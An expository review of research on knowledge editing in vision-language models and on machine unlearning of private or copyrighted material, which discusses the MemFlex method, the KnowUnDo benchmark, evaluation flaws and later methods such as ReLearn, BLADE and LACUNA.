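With MEND, Cheng and colleagues reached 99.4% reliability when editing BLIP-2's language model, but only 65.2% when editing its vision part. The 99.4% counts correct pieces of words, and is the same result as the 98.51% in the table. They suggest that editing the last language layers affects the answer directly, while editing the vision part only changes the language model's input. Facts may also be stored mainly in the language model, which has far more weights.

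The "vision part" in that experiment was the connector, not the image encoder. Li and colleagues used MEND to edit the encoder and found that this, too, worked far less well than editing the language model. They suspect that the connector, which they left unchanged, failed to pass on what the encoder had learned.

When Cheng and colleagues used fine-tuning instead, tuning BLIP-2's connector worked slightly better than tuning its last language layer. On MiniGPT-4 the difference was much larger, with 36.3% exact answers against 0.10%. In VLKEB, fine-tuning the vision part reached between 97% and 100% reliability on all five models. Its portability was also higher than that of language fine-tuning on every model, averaging 44.7% against 26.7%. The difficulty Cheng and colleagues found therefore seems to come largely from MEND, a method designed for language models, and not from the vision part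 itself.

Language edits can also produce the right name for the wrong reason, which is another reason to edit the vision part. In *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) edited models to give a new name for the person in a photograph, for example Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden. When asked for Biden's full name without a picture, the edited models often answered "Donald Trump". LLaVA edited with MEND scored 97.2% on this measure of confusion. The unedited model scored 26.1%, presumably because the scoring counts partial matches.

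Wu and colleagues argue that such a model still identifies the man in the photograph as Biden and has only attached Trump's name to him. Their other tests support this. When they showed LLaVA the photograph and asked about the person's life, such as which university he attended, its answers fitted the old identity 92.2% of the time before a MEND edit and 92.1% after it.

Fine-tuning the vision part lowered that figure to 51.2% and raised the share of answers that fitted the new identity from 40.4% to 54.6%. The confusion score necessarily stayed at 26.1%, because a question without a picture never passes through the vision part. But image locality was only 18.8%, compared with 86.8% for MEND. On another model, Qwen-VL, the share of answers that fitted the new identity rose only from 31.7% to 32.1%.

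False edits like these help to diagnose what a method does, but they can leave the right answer unclear. For example, if an edit makes a model call a nadaswaram (a South Indian wind instrument) an oboe, it is hard to say what the model should call a real oboe. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by correcting only mistakes. They collected 3,216 images of 1,090 instruments, dishes, festivals and other cultural concepts, and edited those that a model had failed to recognise.

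Single edits reliably taught the newer models to name a concept, but the models still could not connect a picture of the concept with what they knew about it. Performance also fell quickly as edits accumulated. The models often had the knowledge before any edit. Given only the names, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 82.8% at describing the concepts but 43.1% at recognising them in pictures.

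Using a larger model did little to close this gap. The score for descriptions rose from 56.2% with the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL to 77.4% with the 32-billion-weight version, while recognition rose only from 34.6% to 36.3%.

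## Can a model forget private or copyrighted material and keep the rest?

In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian and colleagues argue that existing methods don't distinguish between the different things a model knows about a person or a book, so removing J.K. Rowling's address tends to remove knowledge of her best-known book as well. This loss of knowledge that the model should have kept is called excessive unlearning.

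### The authors' reading of the law

Tian and colleagues used copyright and privacy law to decide what belongs in each scope. Section 106(2) of the US copyright statute gives owners the exclusive right to prepare works based on the original, so the researchers put requests to rewrite or continue a story in the Unlearn Scope. Section 107 allows "fair use" for purposes such as criticism and comment, so the Retention Scope holds requests for reviews, recommendations and basic facts such as the publication date. It also holds anything about books whose copyright has expired.

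For personal information, Tian and colleagues cited the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which both include a right to have personal data deleted. They concluded that a model should keep an author's name, genre, birth details and awards, but forget the author's parents, email and home address.

Neither privacy law contains such a list, and birth dates and email addresses are both personal data. The CCPA's right of access, which the paper also cites, lets people see what a business holds about them but does not determine what a chatbot may tell strangers. Courts also judge fair use case by case, not by type of request. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that laws differ between countries and that their categories are incomplete.

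Their benchmark, KnowUnDo, has two parts. The copyright part covers 30 popular books, with 477 questions in the Unlearn Scope and 1,113 in the Retention Scope. The privacy part covers 60 fictitious authors, with 510 and 549 questions respectively. The researchers used GPT-4 to invent the authors and write the questions, then checked the results by hand. Using invented people avoided exposing anyone's real data. The researchers took this approach from TOFU, an earlier benchmark with 200 fictitious authors.

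The Unlearn Scope of the copyright part contains requests such as giving a tragic story a happier ending, not passages that a model might copy out. A model that passes has stopped writing certain kinds of fan fiction but might still be able to reproduce the book's text.

### From gradient ascent to MemFlex

The simplest unlearning method, *gradient ascent*, runs training backwards, adjusting the weights to make a recorded answer less probable. It doesn't specify what the model should say instead. The error it increases also has no upper limit, so the updates can keep damaging the model long after it has stopped giving the private answer.

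A common remedy is to add ordinary training on the answers the model should keep. Each update then makes private answers less likely and retained answers more likely. Tian and colleagues object that this still changes all the trainable weights, so the model loses retained knowledge and has to relearn it. Their method, MemFlex, first chooses which parts of the model to train. This idea comes from locate-then-edit methods, but MemFlex uses gradients to find those parts.

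1. Take a question from the Unlearn Scope, replace its answer with a random one, and calculate the gradient. Do this five times and average the results.
2. Do the same for the Retention Scope.
3. In each module (a block of the model's weights), compare the directions of the two average gradients using their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Select the modules where the cosine is below one threshold and the average size of the unlearning gradient is above another.
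5. Freeze everything else, and train only the selected modules to forget the one scope and keep the other.

This example uses invented gradients, in units of 0.0001, for modules with only two weights each. The thresholds are a cosine of 0.96 and a size of 4 units, which the authors used for LLaMA-2 on privacy.

| Module | Unlearning gradient | Retention gradient | Cosine | Average size | Decision |
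|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 6) | (8, −6) | 0.28 | 7 | Train |
| B | (8, 6) | (4, 3) | 1.00 | 7 | Freeze |
| C | (0, 2) | (5, 0) | 0.00 | 1 | Freeze |

For module A, the cosine is (8 × 8 − 6 × 6) / (10 × 10) = 0.28. Any change to module B that disrupts the private answers would also disrupt the public ones. Module C has little effect on the private answers, so there is little reason to change it.

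MemFlex's actual threshold for direction is lenient. A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees, so the method can select a module even when the two gradients point in nearly the same direction.

### MemFlex keeps more but, on privacy, forgets less

The researchers first trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat on the benchmark's questions and answers using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. They then tried to make the models forget the Unlearn Scope. *Unlearn success* measures how often the model no longer gives the recorded answer, and *retention success* measures how often it still does. These are the results for LLaMA-2, in per cent.

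| Method | Privacy, unlearned | Privacy, retained | Copyright, unlearned | Copyright, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 96.56 | 2.50 | 99.61 | 2.77 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained data | 90.38 | 66.02 | 99.93 | 63.56 |
| MemFlex | 82.95 | 81.80 | 100.00 | 80.18 |

Gradient ascent alone erased nearly everything in both scopes. In privacy unlearning, it also cut LLaMA-2's average on five general tests from 43.95 to 30.25, whereas MemFlex left it at 42.79. The extra training helped only when it used questions from the Retention Scope. With unrelated data instead, privacy retention was 2.44%.

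On copyright, MemFlex was clearly better than the combined method. On privacy, it kept about 16 points more of the knowledge it was meant to retain but forgot about 7 points less of the private knowledge. The paper's headline improvement of 7.97% is the average gain in percentage points over the best baseline, across two models and two domains, with unlearning and retention weighted equally. Someone whose home address is at stake would probably care more about the model forgetting it than about the model remembering who won a literary prize.

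MemFlex also used a learning rate six times that of the other methods, so its updates differed in both size and location. A fairer test of the selection step would train the same number of randomly chosen modules at the same learning rate as MemFlex.

Tian and colleagues report that MemFlex took 11.76% less time per training step than the fastest baseline. That figure excludes the gradient calculations needed to choose the modules. *LUNE* (2025), which uses MemFlex as a baseline, lists those calculations as a drawback.

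An even simpler approach leaves the model unchanged and filters the questions. Tian and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify which scope a privacy question belonged to. It scored 83.63% on unlearning and 96.29% on retention, better than MemFlex on both. But when they put a standard prompt beginning "You are a helpful assistant" in front of each question, the classifier's unlearning score fell to 51.25%. MemFlex held up better under the same change.

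The authors conclude that the classifier does not generalise well enough. A company running a chatbot could fix this failure by passing only the user's question to the classifier, or by training it on prompts of this kind. A stronger objection is that when people download a model, the filter does not come with it.

### Nonsense counts as forgetting

The unlearn success metric counts any answer other than the recorded one as a success. When the researchers asked how fans could reach Priya Gupta, one of the fictitious authors, the LLaMA-2 model treated with MemFlex repeated the word "her". When they asked it to rewrite a story, it repeated "possibly". Both answers count as successes, although no user would accept them and they make it obvious that somebody has tampered with the model.

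A year later, researchers from the same Zhejiang group argued in *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) that a model should answer as if it had never seen the private fact. For Priya Gupta, a good answer would be that fans can use ordinary electronic channels. Their method uses another language model to write vague but relevant answers to many versions of each private question. It then checks the answers for new private details and trains the model to produce them through ordinary fine-tuning.

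They tested ReLearn on KnowUnDo's privacy questions, using a stricter measure based on whether an answer contains the key names and details and whether it contradicts the recorded answer. ReLearn scored 88% on forgetting and 74% on retention. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a less aggressive method related to gradient ascent, scored 99% and 45% when combined with training on retained data. GPT-4o rated the fluency of answers to the forgotten questions at 4.94 out of 5 for ReLearn and 1.12 for NPO. The new forgetting measure still gives nonsense a perfect score, so the separate fluency and relevance ratings are needed to detect it.

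The group had the same problem in a 2025 competition on removing sensitive content. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that merged a model that had forgotten too much with one that had forgotten too little. The entry came second out of 26 teams, but the merged model produced a string of sixes both when asked for a forgotten email address and when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. On 50 general-knowledge questions phrased like the forgotten ones, the model's score fell from 0.88 to 0.35.

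The competition's measures did not catch this. One compared the wording of answers with the recorded text, which can miss an email address leaked in a long reply that otherwise differs from that text. Another tested whether the model's probabilities reveal which texts it was trained on. A score of 0.5 is ideal because it means an observer can only guess. The merged model scored 0.501 in the team's own tests while still producing sixes.

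Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, attribute excessive unlearning to methods that suppress ordinary words along with private ones. In a sentence saying where someone was born, only the name of the city is private, but most methods also lower the probability of "was", "born" and "in", which the model needs to answer other questions. On TOFU, NPO cut a score for the model's remaining usefulness from 0.76 to 0.11.

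Restricting NPO to the private words helped, but that score still fell by 74%. The general words were becoming less probable even though the method no longer targeted them, so the researchers added training to preserve those words and changed how the method suppressed the private ones. Their explanation is compatible with MemFlex's because theirs concerns which words to suppress, while MemFlex's concerns which weights to change.

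### Removing what a model learned last week

KnowUnDo tests whether a method can undo recent fine-tuning. A real person's address would more likely have entered the model during its original training, perhaps in many different forms. The books are a mixed case because the models already contained information about them before the researchers added the benchmark's answers. Tian and colleagues note that this information is stored in both the original weights and the added tables, and that they applied unlearning only to the tables.

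Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, found that which methods work may depend on where the knowledge came from. They treat unlearning as an edit whose new answer is a refusal, such as "I don't know". Unlike gradient ascent, this gives the model a definite answer to produce. They compared editing methods with unlearning methods on 40 real-world facts from the model's original training and 20 facts from invented contracts that they had taught it.

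The table shows how much of the correct answer Llama-2-7B still gave, on a scale from 0 to 1. A good method scores low on facts the model should forget and high on those it should retain. "Gradient difference" here means gradient ascent combined with training on retained data.

| Method | Original training, forgotten | Original training, retained | Fine-tuning, forgotten | Fine-tuning, retained |
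|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The two editing methods, AlphaEdit and WISE, beat gradient difference on facts from the original training. On fine-tuned facts, AlphaEdit destroyed most of what it should have kept, and WISE removed only about a third of what it should have removed. The two sets of facts also differ in subject matter, so their origin may not fully explain the reversal. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that a ranking of methods on KnowUnDo would hold for knowledge from the original training.

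ROME at first left the model useless, as it does after a large number of ordinary edits. Because the same refusal can answer many questions, Li and colleagues joined five questions into one and edited them together. With 80 facts to forget, this raised ROME's combined score to 1.622 out of 2, slightly above gradient difference at 1.596.

Editing did not always produce sensible refusals. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, a model edited with AlphaEdit answered "204 years ago". Twenty human raters judged AlphaEdit's answers to be better when the model wrote a suitable refusal for each question before the edit. With WISE, this made the refusals more relevant to the question but slightly less trustworthy.

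### Gone, or only hidden?

A model may refuse to state a fact that it still stores. *K-Bench* (2026) criticizes the leading unlearning benchmarks for checking the model's output through only one channel and counting a refusal as forgetting, even if the information remains available in other ways. This criticism applies especially to WISE because, like other memory-based methods, it leaves the old fact in the weights.

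Rewording a question is often enough to show that a model still holds a fact it was supposed to forget. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested 13 unlearning methods in much the same way that editing researchers test generalization and portability, partly with questions from ZsRE. For example, a model that has forgotten that Prince William is Prince Charles's son should not be able to give the birthday of Charles's son. The methods consistently failed to generalize, and the researchers also found target facts still present in the models' middle layers.

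A model may also infer a forgotten fact from what it has kept. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes a benchmark, Eval-DU, that tests for this. Such inference complicates the division of knowledge into two scopes, one to forget and one to keep, because retained facts that are harmless individually can together reveal a private one.

KnowUnDo has an advantage over many other tests because the material to forget is hard to separate from the material to keep. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) measured how many of the names in each benchmark appear in both. The overlap was 0.540 for KnowUnDo's privacy part, the highest of all the sets they compared, while TOFU's three sets ranged from 0.006 to 0.047.

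Their method repairs retained knowledge before each forgetting step and stops suppressing a word once the model is uncertain enough about it. On the privacy part, it removed 81% of the private content the model could recall and kept 87% of the original retention quality. Its combined score was 0.605, against 0.546 for the next-best method, although MemFlex was not in the comparison. But Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that the forgetting weakens if someone with access to the weights and the original data trains the model again. They suspect the method changes the weights just enough to pass, with no margin.

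### Does finding the right weights help?

MemFlex assumes that a method can find the weights responsible for private knowledge. Nobody could check this directly, because nobody knew where an ordinary model stores a given fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing in advance where the facts would be stored. They divided invented people into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be kept. They then trained models of 1 and 7 billion weights so that data about each group could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

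They then tested leading unlearning methods, which did well when judged by the models' answers but were highly imprecise in which weights they changed. The supposedly forgotten information could also resurface. A simple gradient-based method, given the true locations of the information in the weights, erased it thoroughly and resisted attempts to bring it back.

This supports MemFlex's premise that finding the right weights helps. The test would be hard for MemFlex itself, though, because the chosen weights are scattered at random through the model. Every large module contains roughly the same share of them, so a method that selects whole modules cannot single them out. Facts may be less scattered in an ordinary model. Tian and colleagues named selection by module as a limitation and suggested working with individual neurons.

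Where a method intervenes in the model may matter too. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from the later parts that extract it for an answer. If a method blocks only the later parts, the fact remains in the model and might come out another way. The paper therefore proposes targeting the lookup stage instead of the parts that tracing methods identify by their effect on the output.

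### Unlearning as a tool for privacy and safety

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because names and addresses are specific, identifiable items. But they argue that the law treats data as either deleted or not, while existing checks can give only a probability that a model has lost it. By the legal standard, MemFlex's 82.95% on private questions does not amount to compliance with a deletion request.

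Barez and colleagues are more doubtful about removing dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a chemical weapon. A model that has forgotten one synthesis route might reconstruct it from ordinary chemistry, or find another. The same knowledge can also help both a doctor and an attacker, so it may not be possible to separate what to forget from what to keep as clearly as KnowUnDo separates an address from a list of awards. They add that unlearning can interfere with other safety measures, and that combining several such measures can make the model progressively worse.
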